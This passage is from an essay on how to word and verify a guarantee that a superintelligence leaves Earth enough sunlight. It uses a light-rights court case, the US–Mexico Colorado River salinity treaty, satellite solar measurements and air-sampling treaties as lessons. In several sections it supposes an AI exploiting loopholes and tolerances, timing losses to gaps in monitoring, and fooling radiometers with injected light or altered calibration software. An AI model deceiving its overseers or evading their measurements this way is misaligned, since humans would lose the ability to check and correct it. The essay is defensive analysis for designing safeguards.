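The Cooper rule would also be useful in a guarantee of sunlight. An AI might dim the Sun and make up the difference with mirrors in orbit, keeping the total above the guaranteed minimum. But the AI could turn the mirrors away at any time. Under the rule, their light would not count towards the minimum unless humans had some means of keeping it.

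### Money in place of light

The residents won but did not get their light back, because the High Court refused to order any demolition. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2014, English judges have had broad discretion to award damages for a nuisance instead of an injunction, although the wrongdoer has to show why they should. Partial demolition might have removed everything above the tenth floor, and the developer could probably have obtained permission to rebuild, this time with the council's protection. Demolishing and replacing the whole block would have cost nearly £250 million. The judge compared this with the perhaps £2 million each household would need to buy an equivalent flat nearby with good light, and also weighed the public benefit of the offices and the waste of destroying them.

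To set the damages, the judge estimated what reasonable parties would have agreed in August 2019, before Arbor rose above the ground. The full-height building was worth roughly £30 million more to the developer than one that respected the residents' rights. He thought the developer would have paid 12.5 per cent of this, £3.75 million, to everyone who could object, with a third going to these two households. He then reduced their shares, partly because they looked high for flats worth around £1 million each, and awarded £500,000 to the Powells and £350,000 to Cooper. Their flats had lost only £60,000 and £20,000 in market value respectively, but Cooper and Stephen Powell had told the court that they wanted their light, not money. Maitland Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Cooper v Ludgate House Limited*, from the barristers who represented the residents, describes the awards as believed to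 be the highest of their kind in a right-to-light case.

A later ruling on legal costs awarded Cooper, who had made a counter-offer of £7 million, only a third of his costs and the Powells two thirds, according to News on the Block's *"Rights to light" ruling gives developers a clearer cost strategy* (2026). Before the trial, the developer had offered £500,000 to Cooper and the same to the Powells, but had complicated the offers with non-monetary conditions, Lewis Silkin's *Part 36 offers* (2026) reports. The judge had expected a possible appeal on the new point of law, but no appeal decision seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

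Damages can be fair to people who could move to another flat. Humans who lost a habitable Earth would have nowhere to move and nothing useful to buy with the money. Weighing costs as the court did would also favour an AI more as its project grew. If £250 million of offices can outweigh the light in two flats, a swarm of collectors that powers a whole civilisation might seem to outweigh much of humans' sunlight. A guarantee would therefore have to rule out that comparison and require the light to be restored.

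It would also have to allow humans to object before construction. The developer sent out its settlement offers in November 2019, shortly after work above ground began, and the judge found that the timing was "not accidental". One of the developer's directors said that an earlier threat of an injunction would not have stopped the work. The judge noted that asking a court to halt a building before it rises calls for a very different assessment from asking it to pull down one that is finished and occupied. For structures in space, the terms could go further and permit only shades and collectors that humans can turn edge-on to the Sun. Restoring the light would then require no demolition, so an AI would have a much weaker case for paying compensation instead.

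## The 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico

A 1944 treaty guarantees Mexico at least 1.5 million acre-feet (1.85 billion cubic metres) of Colorado River water a year from the United States. The United States has typically delivered the required volume, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). But the treaty set no limit on salt, and from 1961 the water was so salty that it threatened crops in the Mexicali Valley, just south of the border.

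### Salt from the Wellton-Mohawk district

All irrigation water contains some dissolved salt. Crops take up the water and leave most of the salt behind, so water draining off a field is saltier than the water applied to it. Salty groundwater had built up beneath the fields of Wellton-Mohawk, an irrigation district in Arizona. In September 1961 the district began pumping it into the Gila River, which joins the Colorado upstream of Morelos Dam, where Mexico diverts most of its share.

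The effect was largest in winter. In May 1962 the US ambassador to Mexico, Thomas Mann, told the State Department that the salinity of Mexico's water had risen from under 1,000 parts per million in the winter of 1960 to between 2,500 and 2,800 a year later (*Memorandum from Ambassador Mann to Edwin M. Martin, May 19*). The yearly figures were lower, at about 800 parts per million for 1960 and 1,500 for 1962 (Dregne 1975, *Salinity Aspects of the Colorado River Agreement*). The drainage contained around 6,000 parts per million of salt, so it needed to make up only about 13 per cent of the flow to cause the yearly rise.

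Mexico would have seemed to be doing well if judged by volume alone. In winter it received an average of 1,340 cubic feet of water a second, although it had to accept only 900.

Mann valued the valley's winter production at $30 million and warned that Mexico might have to give up all of it to avoid ruining the soil permanently. By early 1973, estimates of Mexico's possible claim for crop losses and other damage ran as high as $144 million, according to Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* to President Nixon. Those losses would have been hard to attribute. Dregne notes that salt had been building up in Mexicali's soils for decades, partly because canals leaked and fields drained poorly. Dry years and the filling of Lake Powell, a new American reservoir, had also reduced the surplus water reaching Mexico.

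### Two readings of "any and all sources"

The treaty allots Mexico water from the Colorado "from any and all sources". The Wellton-Mohawk district argued that this included its salty groundwater. American officials defending the treaty before the US Senate had similarly testified that Mexico would have to accept the runoff from normal farming however salty it was, and one predicted that it might eventually reach 2,700 parts per million. Hearings in the Mexican Senate showed that Mexico had understood the text differently. Mann concluded that there had been "no meeting of the minds".

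Mexico wanted the Wellton-Mohawk district to keep a salt balance. *The Colorado River Salinity Problem with Mexico* (Brownell and Eaton, 1975) defines this as returning the same tonnage of salt to the river as the district took out. Under this rule, a district that took in 100 litres of water and returned 25 could return water four times as salty as it took in. But Wellton-Mohawk's drainage contained about four times the tonnage of salt that the district took in.

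Mann was inclined to think the American witnesses had read the treaty correctly, but he did not seriously expect the United States to win at the International Court of Justice. The district was emptying an underground lake of salty water into the river, suddenly and without notice. Mann argued that no court could allow this, because the precedent would ruin irrigated farming. Mexico could therefore appeal to general principles of law that the treaty did not spell out, while humans dealing with a superintelligence might have only the wording of their guarantee.

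President Kennedy acknowledged to Mexico's president, Adolfo López Mateos, that the treaty had no provisions on salt, but said the United States should help "in a friendly spirit", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of conversation, June 29* (1962). Kennedy also ruled out changing the treaty, because the Senate would not approve it.

### Twelve years of partial repairs

The governments instead used minutes, which are decisions of the International Boundary and Water Commission (IBWC), a joint body with a section from each country. Minutes carry out the treaty and become binding once the US State Department and Mexico's foreign ministry approve them, an IBWC official said at a meeting recorded by the Colorado River Board of California (2026).

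Minute 218, adopted in 1965, was a five-year arrangement that cost the United States $12 million and left both sides' legal claims open, according to *Updating the Hoover Dam Documents*, a US government history. The arrangement extended the district's drain so that the saltiest water could bypass Morelos Dam. By 1971 the water offered to Mexico averaged 1,245 parts per million, still above the 1,230 that Mexico considered the limit for its farmers' use.

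Mexico responded by letting the rest of the drainage flow past unused, although it counted towards its guaranteed 1.5 million acre-feet. Dregne puts the unused water at 40,000 to 75,000 acre-feet a year, up to 5 per cent of the guarantee. Mexico was giving up quantity to get the quality it thought the treaty had already promised. Under a 1972 minute, the United States had to replace some of the discarded water.

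The IBWC's *Minute No. 242* (1973) provided the lasting solution. It covers about 1.36 million acre-feet delivered above Morelos Dam. The average salinity of this water over a year may be no more than 115 parts per million, plus or minus 30, above the average at Imperial Dam, the last major point upstream where American farmers divert water. In practice, the IBWC treats any difference up to 145 parts per million as compliant. The limit took effect in June 1974, more than twelve years after Mexico's first protest.

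The United States planned to meet the limit with a desalting plant at Yuma, Arizona. It also paid for a concrete canal about 50 miles long to carry brine and untreated drainage to the Santa Clara Slough, near the Gulf of California. The plant was built but has run only briefly. More than fifty years later, the United States still relies on what it called an interim measure, which is to send the drainage down the canal and replace that volume with other water. In 2024 it sent 134,618 acre-feet down the canal, according to IBWC's *Colorado River Salinity Operations Under International Boundary and Water Commission* (2026).

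Nixon's budget office foresaw that the desalting plant might not be the cheapest solution. It wanted to negotiate only the permitted difference in salinity and let the United States choose the means later. Minute 242 limits that difference but doesn't require the plant, so Mexico still got better water when the plant stood idle. A floor on sunlight would likewise set the amount that must reach Earth and leave the means open.

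The discarded drainage also created a marsh of about 15,000 acres, the Ciénega de Santa Clara, which now supports more than 260 species of birds. Running the desalting plant at full capacity would deprive the marsh of much of its water. A temporary remedy is harder to replace with a permanent one once people and wildlife depend on it.

### Relative and fixed limits

Minute 242 sets no limit on salinity at Imperial Dam. In 1973 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the river's dams, expected salinity there to rise from about 850 parts per million to 1,200 by 1980 without control measures. The United States could then have complied with the Minute while delivering water to Mexico at 1,315 parts per million, saltier than the water Mexico had rejected in 1971.

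The table compares the relative limit with a hypothetical fixed limit of 995 parts per million, which is 850 plus the permitted 145. The measured figures come from the IBWC, whose reported differences reflect rounding.

| Year | Imperial Dam (ppm) | Above Morelos Dam (ppm) | Difference | Relative limit | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, as forecast | 1,200 | 1,315 | 115 | Met | Broken |
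| 1980, as measured | 755 | 740 | −15 | Met | Met |
| 2019 | 665 | 814 | 149 | Broken | Met |
| 2024 | 720 | 859 | 138 | Met | Met |

The forecast was wrong, partly because of wet years and partly because a US programme has cut the river's yearly salt load by more than 1.2 million tons. The programme is meant to improve the water that Americans use, and Mexico benefits because it is downstream. A relative limit works well here because the stronger party also needs clean water at the reference point, whereas a superintelligence would not need sunlight that suits plants.

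A relative limit does make attribution easier, because it subtracts changes that affect both measuring points. If drought makes the whole river saltier, the difference in salinity between the dams still shows how much salt was added between them. Humans could likewise compare sunlight at the Earth with readings from their own instrument closer to the Sun. A drop at both would suggest that the Sun had dimmed, while a drop only at the Earth would point to something in between. But a shade closer to the Sun than both instruments would dim both readings, so the guarantee would also need a fixed minimum.

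### What the salinity limit still permits

The limit applies to a yearly average weighted by volume, but a few weeks of salty water can harm crops. When salinity at Imperial Dam is 720 parts per million, the average for Mexico may be as high as 865. A tenth of the year's water could arrive at 1,800 if the rest averaged about 760. If that tenth came in winter, it could damage the same crops that the drainage threatened in 1961.

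Because of where salinity is measured, the limit also leaves out the water Mexico receives farther south, around San Luis, which is about 140,000 acre-feet a year. Minute 242 requires only that this water be about as salty as usual. In 2024 it averaged 1,191 parts per million. If the limit had covered all the water together, Mexico's water would have averaged about 170 parts per million saltier than the water at Imperial Dam that year.

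The limit also counts all dissolved salts alike. Mann noted in his memo that the drainage was especially high in sodium, which damages soil structure, so two deliveries with the same total salt could affect a field differently. A limit on total sunlight has the same weakness, because a swarm could replace visible light with infrared without changing the total.

The tolerance of 30 parts per million has become part of the allowance. From 2000 to 2024 the difference averaged 134 by the American count and fell below 115 in only one year, 2005. An AI would probably treat a tolerance the same way, so humans should choose the outer limit as carefully as if it were the target.

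### Who takes the samples

Each country tests the water in its own laboratory, and their results differ. Minute 242 allows for this by setting the limit at 121 parts per million, plus or minus 30, by Mexico's count. IBWC reported that in 2004 the difference was one part per million over the limit by Mexico's count but well within it by the American count. In 2019 the United States exceeded the limit by its own count, at 149, but met it by Mexico's, at 140, according to IBWC's *Colorado River Salinity Operations Under International Boundary and Water Commission Minute 242* (2023). Minute 242 does not specify which count prevails, and it sets no penalty.

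Mexico has an independent laboratory, but it relies on American staff to collect the water at both dams and send part of it to Mexico. During the US government shutdown of December 2018 and January 2019, nobody took samples, so the IBWC left those days out of the salinity calculation. Under a later minute, the United States also funds, installs and runs the electronic salinity monitors at the main measuring points (IBWC 2024). This arrangement may be adequate between two governments whose scientists meet regularly, but it would not be with a superintelligence, which could send humans a sample taken from a different source.

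Whether the water meets the salinity limit can depend on how salinity is calculated. Mexico now leaves some of its allotment in Lake Mead, a reservoir upstream, and the calculation counts that water as if it had been delivered at the salinity measured at Imperial Dam. In 2024 the net amount left there was about a tenth of the total. Without it, the average would have been roughly 150 parts per million higher than at Imperial Dam, which is over the limit. Both countries agreed to the method, and there is a case for it, because water left upstream can no longer dilute the drainage. But the reported average is no longer the average salinity of the water that reaches farmers.

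### Sharing a shortage

In an "extraordinary drought", the United States may reduce Mexico's deliveries in proportion to cuts in its own water use. The treaty doesn't define the term, so the two countries have worked out the details in agreements called minutes. In 2024, under the International Boundary and Water Commission's *Minute No. 323* (2017), they reduced Mexico's allotment by 50,000 acre-feet.

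The cuts will soon be much larger. Lake Mead and Lake Powell recently fell to their lowest levels since they were first filled, as PBS reported in *Federal officials announce water cuts as Colorado River supplies continue to plunge*. On 2 September 2026 the two countries signed Minute 334, which cuts Mexico's deliveries by 250,000 acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028. Users in Arizona, California and Nevada are to give up 1.25 million acre-feet a year, according to WaterWorld's *U.S., Mexico agree to Colorado River operating measures through 2028* (2026). Each cut is a sixth of the normal entitlement. The minute also sets up a trial programme for managing salinity and provides for talks on further cuts in 2028 if forecasts worsen.

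Winslow (2026) reports in *U.S. and Mexico strike Colorado River deal* that the American states that share the river have still not agreed among themselves. Nevada sued the federal government in August over its management plan. Mexico and the United States will have to negotiate again before Minute 334 expires at the end of 2028.

Proportional cuts seem fair between neighbours who both depend on the river, but they would be dangerous in a guarantee of sunlight. A superintelligence that gave up a sixth of its energy might only have to postpone some projects, while losing a sixth of the Earth's sunlight would probably freeze much of the planet. The guaranteed minimum should therefore have no exception for shortages, least of all one that the other party can declare.

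The treaty also covers the Rio Grande basin, where Mexico is upstream and owes the United States 1.75 million acre-feet over each five-year cycle. A debt can therefore build up for years before it counts as a breach. After falling behind in the last cycle, Mexico promised in January 2026 to deliver at least 350,000 acre-feet every year and repay what it owed, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Mexico commits to water deliveries* (2026). In October, Mexico said it had met the first year's target, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico Says It Met Its US Water Pledge* (2026).

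### Why the United States agreed to the repair

The United States controlled the river and could have kept sending salty water. Mann expected that if it did, Mexico would go to the International Court of Justice, win the support of Latin American governments and give the Soviet bloc material for propaganda. Eleven years later Kissinger expected the United States to lose in court, with enormous financial and political harm. When he recommended the final agreement that August, its estimated cost was $110 million to $130 million. The agreement was also an opportunity to remove what he called the largest single irritant in relations with Mexico.

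In return, Mexico accepted the saltier San Luis water as part of its guarantee and received no cash damages for twelve years of losses. Mexico also had some leverage, because it had recently built wells near the border that could pump about 160,000 acre-feet a year of groundwater originating in the United States. Minute 242 capped each country's pumping there at that amount.

Few of these motives would apply to a superintelligence. No court could compel it, and humans could not count on goodwill like Kennedy's or on its concern for its reputation. Once it had its own factories and power supply in space, humans would not control anything it needed. They might have leverage earlier, while it still depended on their electricity, chips or permission to launch, so that would be the time to test the agreement's wording for loopholes.

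Mann's point about precedent may be the most promising. American farmers needed a general rule against dumping salt on downstream users, and it was hard to justify excluding Mexicans from its protection. A civilisation of many AIs might need similar rules against shading one another's collectors or heating one another's machines. Humans would be safer under a rule that the AIs also needed, provided its limits were strict enough for living things.

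Even with all its motives, the United States took more than twelve years to put a lasting limit into effect. Mexicali's farmers lived through the delay because the damage was partial and they could let some of the bad water go by. Humans could not wait that long for sunlight. The guarantee would need a provisional rule for any harm its drafters had missed, such as restoring the previous conditions as soon as humans objected and negotiating afterwards. It should also keep its protections in force during the talks, because a superintelligence would be a far better negotiator than the humans.

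## Measuring sunlight: how the solar constant was corrected

Satellites have measured total solar irradiance continuously since 1978, but for decades their readings differed by several watts per square metre. Early readings from Nimbus-7 were about 1,372. Later ones clustered around 1,365 or 1,366, which became the accepted value. In 2003 NASA launched the Total Irradiance Monitor (TIM), which read 4.6 watts lower. In *A new, lower value of total solar irradiance*, Kopp and Lean (2011) concluded that TIM was right and that the Sun had not changed. They put the value at 1,360.8 ± 0.5 watts per square metre during the 2008 minimum of the Sun's 11-year activity cycle.

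The old value was therefore about a third of a per cent too high. The error was nearly three times the natural variation over a solar cycle, about 1.6 watts, and more than three times the uncertainty scientists had stated, 1.3 watts. The second comparison is more worrying for anyone drafting a guarantee, because they would base their tolerance on the stated uncertainty. If drafters had set a floor in 2000 at 0.1 per cent below the accepted value, or 1,364 watts, TIM's readings three years later would have indicated a breach even though the other party had done nothing.

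### How a cavity radiometer works

All these satellites use a cavity radiometer. Its main part is a small blackened cavity that absorbs nearly all the light entering it, while a heater keeps it at a constant temperature. When a shutter opens and lets in sunlight, the heater needs less power, and the reduction equals the power of the absorbed light. Dividing that power by the area of the opening gives the irradiance. TIM's opening is half a square centimetre, so its heater power drops by about 0.068 watts:

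0.068 W / 0.00005 m² = 1,360 watts per square metre.

This method measures sunlight by measuring electrical power and the size of a hole. The hole is about 8 millimetres wide, and an error of 0.004 millimetres in its width would change the result by 0.1 per cent.

Sunlight also damages the black coating over time, so the cavity absorbs less light and the Sun seems to fade. *Towards Understanding Stellar Radial Velocity Jitter as a Function of Wavelength* (2014) describes TIM's four cavities, which are arranged in two pairs. In each pair, one cavity takes in sunlight while a heater warms the other to match. Operators expose one pair much less often than the other, so a growing difference between their readings shows how much the more exposed pair has degraded.

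### Finding the stray light

The older instruments had a wide opening at the front and the precisely measured hole deep inside. They let in two to three times as much light as they were meant to measure, and some of the excess scattered into the cavity. TIM has this smaller hole at the front, which keeps the excess light out.

To test this explanation, a University of Colorado laboratory built a vacuum chamber with a steady beam as strong as sunlight. Researchers could slide a radiometer out of the beam and put a reference radiometer in exactly the same place. The reference was cooled to a very low temperature and calibrated against the US national standard. Researchers could also widen the beam so that it covered the whole front of the instrument instead of just the precise hole. A perfect radiometer would give the same irradiance with both beam widths, so any increase had to come from stray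 light.

The table gives three of Kopp and Lean's results, each the difference from the reference when the front of the instrument was fully lit. VIRGO is a radiometer on a European-American solar observatory, and PREMOS flew on the French satellite Picard.

| Instrument tested | Total difference | Due to stray light | Due to measuring power wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIM, ground copy | −0.04% | None expected | −0.04% |
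| PREMOS, flight unit | +0.64% | 0.04% | 0.63% |
| VIRGO, ground copy | +0.90% | 0.15% | 0.73% |

The error from stray light was clearly real, but in two of the instruments a poorly understood error in measuring power was larger. Kopp and Lean still considered scattering and diffraction the likely cause of most of the disagreement in orbit. *Recent variability of the solar spectral irradiance* (2013) gives a different explanation for VIRGO, whose calibration depended on the World Radiometric Reference, a standard maintained with a group of ground-based instruments. Stray light in those instruments could have biased the standard, and therefore VIRGO. Later laboratory work found that the standard read about 0.3 per cent too high.

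Other instruments have supported the lower value. Correcting ACRIM3, a third older instrument, for stray light brought its readings within 0.5 watts of TIM's, according to *Reconstruction of total and spectral solar irradiance from 1974 to 2013* (2014). PREMOS, which two separate facilities calibrated before launch, agreed with TIM about as closely in orbit.

### Accuracy and stability

An instrument's accuracy is how close its readings come to the true value. Its stability is whether it would give the same reading for the same sunlight years later. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is inaccurate but stable, so it still shows whether someone is losing weight.

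TIM is accurate to 0.035 per cent, but it drifts by only about 0.001 per cent a year. After five and a half years that drift could amount to 0.07 watts, about as much as TIM and VIRGO had diverged over the same period, according to *Reconstruction of total solar irradiance 1974-2009* (2012). A guarantee could therefore set its floor relative to the readings of a particular group of instruments before the agreement began. Errors like the one Kopp and Lean corrected would then cancel out. The climate also responds more to changes in sunlight than to its exact level, as the geologist Friedhelm Steinhilber pointed out in Physics World's *Sun provides Earth with less energy than we thought*.

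A relative floor has its own weakness because it requires an unbroken record. Each new satellite must overlap with an old one so that scientists can measure the offset between them. Between 1989 and 1991 there was a gap between two of the better instruments. The missing measurements can't be made now, so researchers filled the gap with data from poorer instruments. One reconstruction shows sunlight rising by about 1 watt between the solar minima of 1986 and 1996, while others show no rise.

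Absolute accuracy is now about 0.03 per cent, or 0.4 watts, according to *Irradiance Variations of the Sun and Sun-Like Stars* (2021). TSIS-1, which has been on the International Space Station since 2017, is one of the instruments that have confirmed the lower value. Spectral irradiance, the amount at each wavelength, is harder to measure. TSIS-1 measures it to within roughly 0.3 per cent over most of the visible and near infrared, and to within a little over 1 per cent in much of the ultraviolet. The separate floors for bands of wavelengths suggested earlier would therefore need wider tolerances than the floor on the total. Within those tolerances, a party could take a little from one band and add it to another.

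### Earth's energy imbalance

Sunlight is only one of the flows that could change. The Earth's energy imbalance is the energy the planet absorbs minus the heat it sends back to space, so a positive imbalance means the planet is gaining heat. It averaged 1.12 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface over 2013–25, about 40 per cent more than in 2006–18, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post: How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming*. That is about 570 terawatts over the whole planet, nearly 30 times human energy use. The World Meteorological Organization says the imbalance reached a record in 2025 and may have risen again in 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *WMO Says Earth’s Energy Imbalance Set a 2025 Record* (2026).

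NASA's CERES instruments measure from orbit the sunlight Earth reflects and the infrared it emits. Their data show Earth's energy imbalance growing by 0.44 watts per decade between 2001 and 2025, plus or minus 0.20. *Top-of-atmosphere radiation over the last millennium reconstructed from proxies* (2025) finds this far greater than any comparable trend in its reconstruction of pre-industrial centuries. Greenhouse gases, cleaner air and changes in cloud all contribute, and scientists are still working out how much each matters.

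Satellites track changes in the imbalance much better than they measure its size. About 340 watts per square metre arrive and nearly as much leaves, so a one per cent error in the outgoing flow would be three times the imbalance. Kopp and Lean noted that satellite estimates had ranged from 3 to 7 watts when the real figure was thought to be 0.85. Scientists therefore set the average level of the CERES record using measurements of heat in the ocean, which takes up about nine tenths of the surplus.

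Most of the ocean data come from Argo, an international network of several thousand robotic floats that measure temperature, mostly down to 2,000 metres. *Locally stationary Argo ocean heat content estimates* (2026) finds a clear drop in the ocean's heat uptake in 2015–16 that CERES did not record. The two records differ less when averaged over three years. *Improved Global Ocean Heat Content Estimation by Modeling Vertical Spatio-Temporal Dependence* (2026) uses the relationship between temperatures at different depths to reduce the uncertainty, especially for 2004–08, when data were sparse. Over 2001–25 the ocean data show a trend of about 0.30 watts per decade, lower than the satellites' 0.44, but the difference is within the combined uncertainty.

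Comparing the satellite and float records could reveal heat that neither can identify alone. TIM points at the Sun and CERES points at the Earth, so both would miss infrared arriving from a swarm of collectors elsewhere in the sky, but the ocean would still absorb it. If the swarm added 1 watt per square metre, the Earth would gain about that much more than the satellite data could account for, and a few years of data should make the difference obvious. However, scientists might mistake it for a calibration error and adjust it away, since they already adjust CERES to fit the ocean data.

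A cap on the imbalance itself would be less useful because a party could exceed it and blame human emissions, as it could with a limit on temperature.

### Old satellites and late replacements

Scientific American's *Three NASA Climate Satellites Are Dying. There's No Plan to Replace Them* describes how CERES instruments were recently working on only four satellites, all ageing. Terra stopped collecting science data on 1 December 2026, as NASA (2026) had announced two weeks before. Its mission was planned for six years and lasted 27. A NASA data centre's notice, *Suomi NPP Data Product Delivery To Cease On November 1, 2026*, gave a provisional end date for Suomi NPP. NASA's plans for Aqua are unclear. An editor's note in NASA's *Terra: The End of An Era* gives September 2027 as the projected end of Aqua's science, but NASA's *Aqua Earth-Observing Satellite Mission* page scheduled the start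 of its shutdown for autumn 2026. NOAA-20, in orbit since 2017, may soon be the only one of the four left.

Libera, the successor to CERES, is due to launch in 2027. Engineers attached it to its satellite in March 2026, according to SciJinks' *Learn more*. Scientific American puts that satellite's expected life at only about seven years. TSIS-1 also has a planned successor, TSIS-2. NASA (2026) argued in slides from May that cutting Libera or TSIS-2 would be "a huge waste" because most of the money had already been spent.

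If NOAA-20 failed before Libera was working, scientists could not line up the two records directly. A break in the record of total sunlight would do less damage, because modern radiometers are accurate enough to limit the error to between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent. A party that wanted to take that much sunlight undetected would do best to start during a gap. To rely on a guarantee, humans would need several working instruments of each kind and spares ready to launch, which is more than they have now.

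### Testing a tolerance of 0.1 per cent

Suppose the guarantee allowed sunlight to fall by at most 0.1 per cent, or 1.36 watts per square metre. Large groups of sunspots can dim the Sun by up to 0.34 per cent for days or weeks, which would breach a strict daily floor. The solar cycle would affect even a yearly floor. If drafters measured the 0.1 per cent from a solar maximum, sunlight would naturally fall below the floor at the next minimum. Measuring from a minimum would let a party take about 0.22 per cent of sunlight at the maximum and still comply.

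Comparing each reading with the sunlight expected from the Sun's visible activity would be better. Kopp and Lean modelled this expected sunlight from sunspots and faculae, the bright patches that accompany them. Their model accounted for 92 per cent of the variation TIM recorded, leaving a typical daily difference of 0.09 watts. A sudden, lasting loss of 1.36 watts would be 15 times that, so humans would notice it within a day. Venus provided a natural test in June 2004, when TIM recorded the dip as the planet crossed the Sun's face and blocked almost 0.1 per cent of the light.

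Smaller losses take longer to confirm. Errors in the model can persist while the same sunspots stay in view, so a cautious calculation includes only one independent reading per 27-day rotation of the Sun, or about 13.5 a year. The uncertainty in a yearly average is then 0.09 / √13.5, or 0.025 watts. Comparing the year before a change with the year after raises this to 0.035, and a year of instrument drift raises it to about 0.037. If humans required a change of three times the uncertainty before accusing anyone, the smallest change they could establish in a year would be 0.11 watts, or just under 0.01 per cent.

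| Loss of sunlight | Time needed to detect it | Eventual cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, all at once | A day | About 0.2°C |
| 0.01%, all at once | A year | About 0.02°C |
| 0.1%, spread over ten years | Two years | About 0.2°C |
| 0.1%, spread over a century | Most of the century, if at all | About 0.2°C |

The temperatures are based on an eventual warming of 3°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. A 0.1 per cent loss of sunlight reduces the amount absorbed by 0.24 watts per square metre, about a sixteenth of the effect of a doubling. Kopp and Lean used the solar cycle to estimate a quick response of 0.6°C per watt per square metre, which would give 0.14°C of cooling within a few years, but they noted that climate models respond half as strongly or less. Either way, the cooling would be small compared with the roughly 1.4°C of warming humans have already caused.

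The slowest loss in the table would be hard to detect because TIM's readings drift at the same rate, 0.001 per cent a year. Humans would have to compare two instruments calibrated decades apart, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.05 per cent. A change in the Sun itself could also be the cause. Estimates of how much it brightened after the Maunder Minimum, a period of low solar activity that ended in the early 1700s, range from 0.05 to 0.13 per cent over about 80 years.

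A tolerance of 0.1 per cent therefore seems reasonable. It is wide enough for today's instruments to check and narrow enough that using all of it would do little harm. A tolerance of 0.01 per cent would suit sudden changes but would cause false accusations over longer periods. The agreement could include both, with the tighter limit applying to any change within a year. It should also limit the total loss since the agreement began, because otherwise a party could take another 0.1 per cent each time a new instrument reset the baseline.

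### Tampering with the instruments

All of this assumes that nobody tampers with the readings. TIM's opening is so small that an extra 68 microwatts of light, less than a tenth of the power of an ordinary laser pointer, would hide a 0.1 per cent loss of sunlight. The light would have to come from close to the Sun's direction, because the instrument accepts light only from a narrow part of the sky, but that would not be difficult for a party that already had machines between the Earth and the Sun. A camera beside the radiometer might detect the extra point of light. A second satellite thousands of kilometres away would probably be outside a narrow beam, so it would still measure the loss.

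Changing the software would be easier still. A fading Sun and an ageing cavity both lower the reading, and software corrects for the ageing. An AI that controlled the software could exaggerate that correction to hide a real loss of sunlight from the published record. Humans could guard against this by keeping the raw readings and having several groups process them separately on computers the AI cannot reach.

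Shared calibration is a weakness even when no one is trying to exploit it. An error in the World Radiometric Reference spread to the instruments that depended on it. The Colorado laboratory that built the chamber also built TIM, so it was judging its own instrument. The result is more convincing because the chamber was linked to the US national standard and PREMOS was calibrated separately at Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

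A measurement record is harder to fake when the instruments have many owners who work separately. Chinese weather satellites have carried sunlight radiometers since 2008, and one launched in 2021 carries a Swiss-built radiometer next to a Chinese one. An AI trying to fake the sunlight record would have to deceive the Chinese and Swiss teams as well as NASA. The Argo floats belong to around 30 countries, so tampering with them one at a time would be hard, but their data pass through two global data centres. An oceanographer who distrusted those centres could still check the data by lowering a thermometer from a ship.

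### What simple tools can establish

People measured the strength of sunlight from the ground for more than a century before satellites. In the 1830s the French physicist Claude Pouillet pointed a blackened container of water at the Sun and timed how fast it warmed. He estimated the solar constant at about 1,230 watts per square metre, roughly 10 per cent too low. Anyone can repeat the experiment. Clear midday sunshine on a blackened surface of 100 square centimetres supplies about 10 watts, enough to warm half a litre of water by nearly 3°C in ten minutes if little heat escapes.

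The air absorbs and scatters part of the sunlight, but an observer can correct for that by measuring the direct beam at different times of day. When the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light passes through twice as much air as when it is overhead. If one thickness of air lets through a fraction t of the light, two let through t². An observer who measured 1,000 watts with the Sun overhead and 735 with it at 30 degrees could calculate the strength above the atmosphere:

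1,000² / 735 ≈ 1,360 watts per square metre.

The method assumes that the air stays the same between readings, and it works properly only for one narrow band of wavelengths at a time. Careful observers on high mountains can get within about 1 per cent of the true value, while a person with homemade equipment might get within 5 or 10 per cent.

A single large shade would be visible even if it blocked very little light. In 2004 and 2012, people wearing eclipse glasses saw Venus as a small black dot on the Sun when it blocked 0.1 per cent of the sunlight. A shade that blocked the same amount would also be visible to them, but a swarm of small shades with the same total effect would not.

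A simple spectroscope, made from a narrow slit and a prism, could help expose replacement light. Sunlight contains thousands of dark lines at wavelengths that gases in the Sun's outer layers absorb, and a lamp with a smooth spectrum would partly fill them in. But a superintelligence could build lamps that copied the lines, and mirrors, which reflect real sunlight, would preserve them. To detect mirrors, an observer would have to look for light arriving from a direction other than the Sun's.

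## Nuclear fallout and a banned gas: treaties checked by sampling air

Radioactive debris and industrial gases arrive on the wind, diluted in ordinary air, so humans have to sample the air to detect them, whereas they can measure sunlight by pointing an instrument at the Sun. Two treaties depend on air sampling. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids underground nuclear explosions that send radioactive debris across a border, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out gases that thin the ozone layer. Air samples have revealed apparent breaches of both treaties, but only the gas case led to a clear finding and a correction.

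### Debris outside the border

The 1963 treaty bans all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground explosions are legal unless they cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible, according to the UK government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964). This clause limits what crosses a border, but it specifies no amount, method of measurement or penalty.

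American agencies disagreed within a year about what the treaty meant. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the tests, wanted to try digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. It argued that debris was "not present" if its concentration was small compared with the limits in health guidelines. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that nothing in the text allowed small amounts. U. Alexis Johnson's *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* set out both views in 1964 without choosing between them. It suggested keeping the AEC's reading in reserve to rebut any Soviet charges after an accident.

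In *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, Nordyke (1996) reports that the AEC used a different standard for its own digging experiments. Debris abroad would count as a violation only if there was enough of it to show that it came from a recent test in the country responsible. The Russian text of the treaty, which is equally authentic, uses a word closer to "fallout". Nordyke thinks this would permit radioactive gases to cross a border, since gases do not settle on the ground.

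| Reading of the clause | What makes a breach | How a party could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Any debris at all | Accuse others over trivial leaks |
| Attributable | Enough debris to trace to a recent test | Disguise the debris |
| Health-based | A concentration that matters under health guidelines | Release a little, many times |
| Russian text | Fallout that settles | Release only gas |

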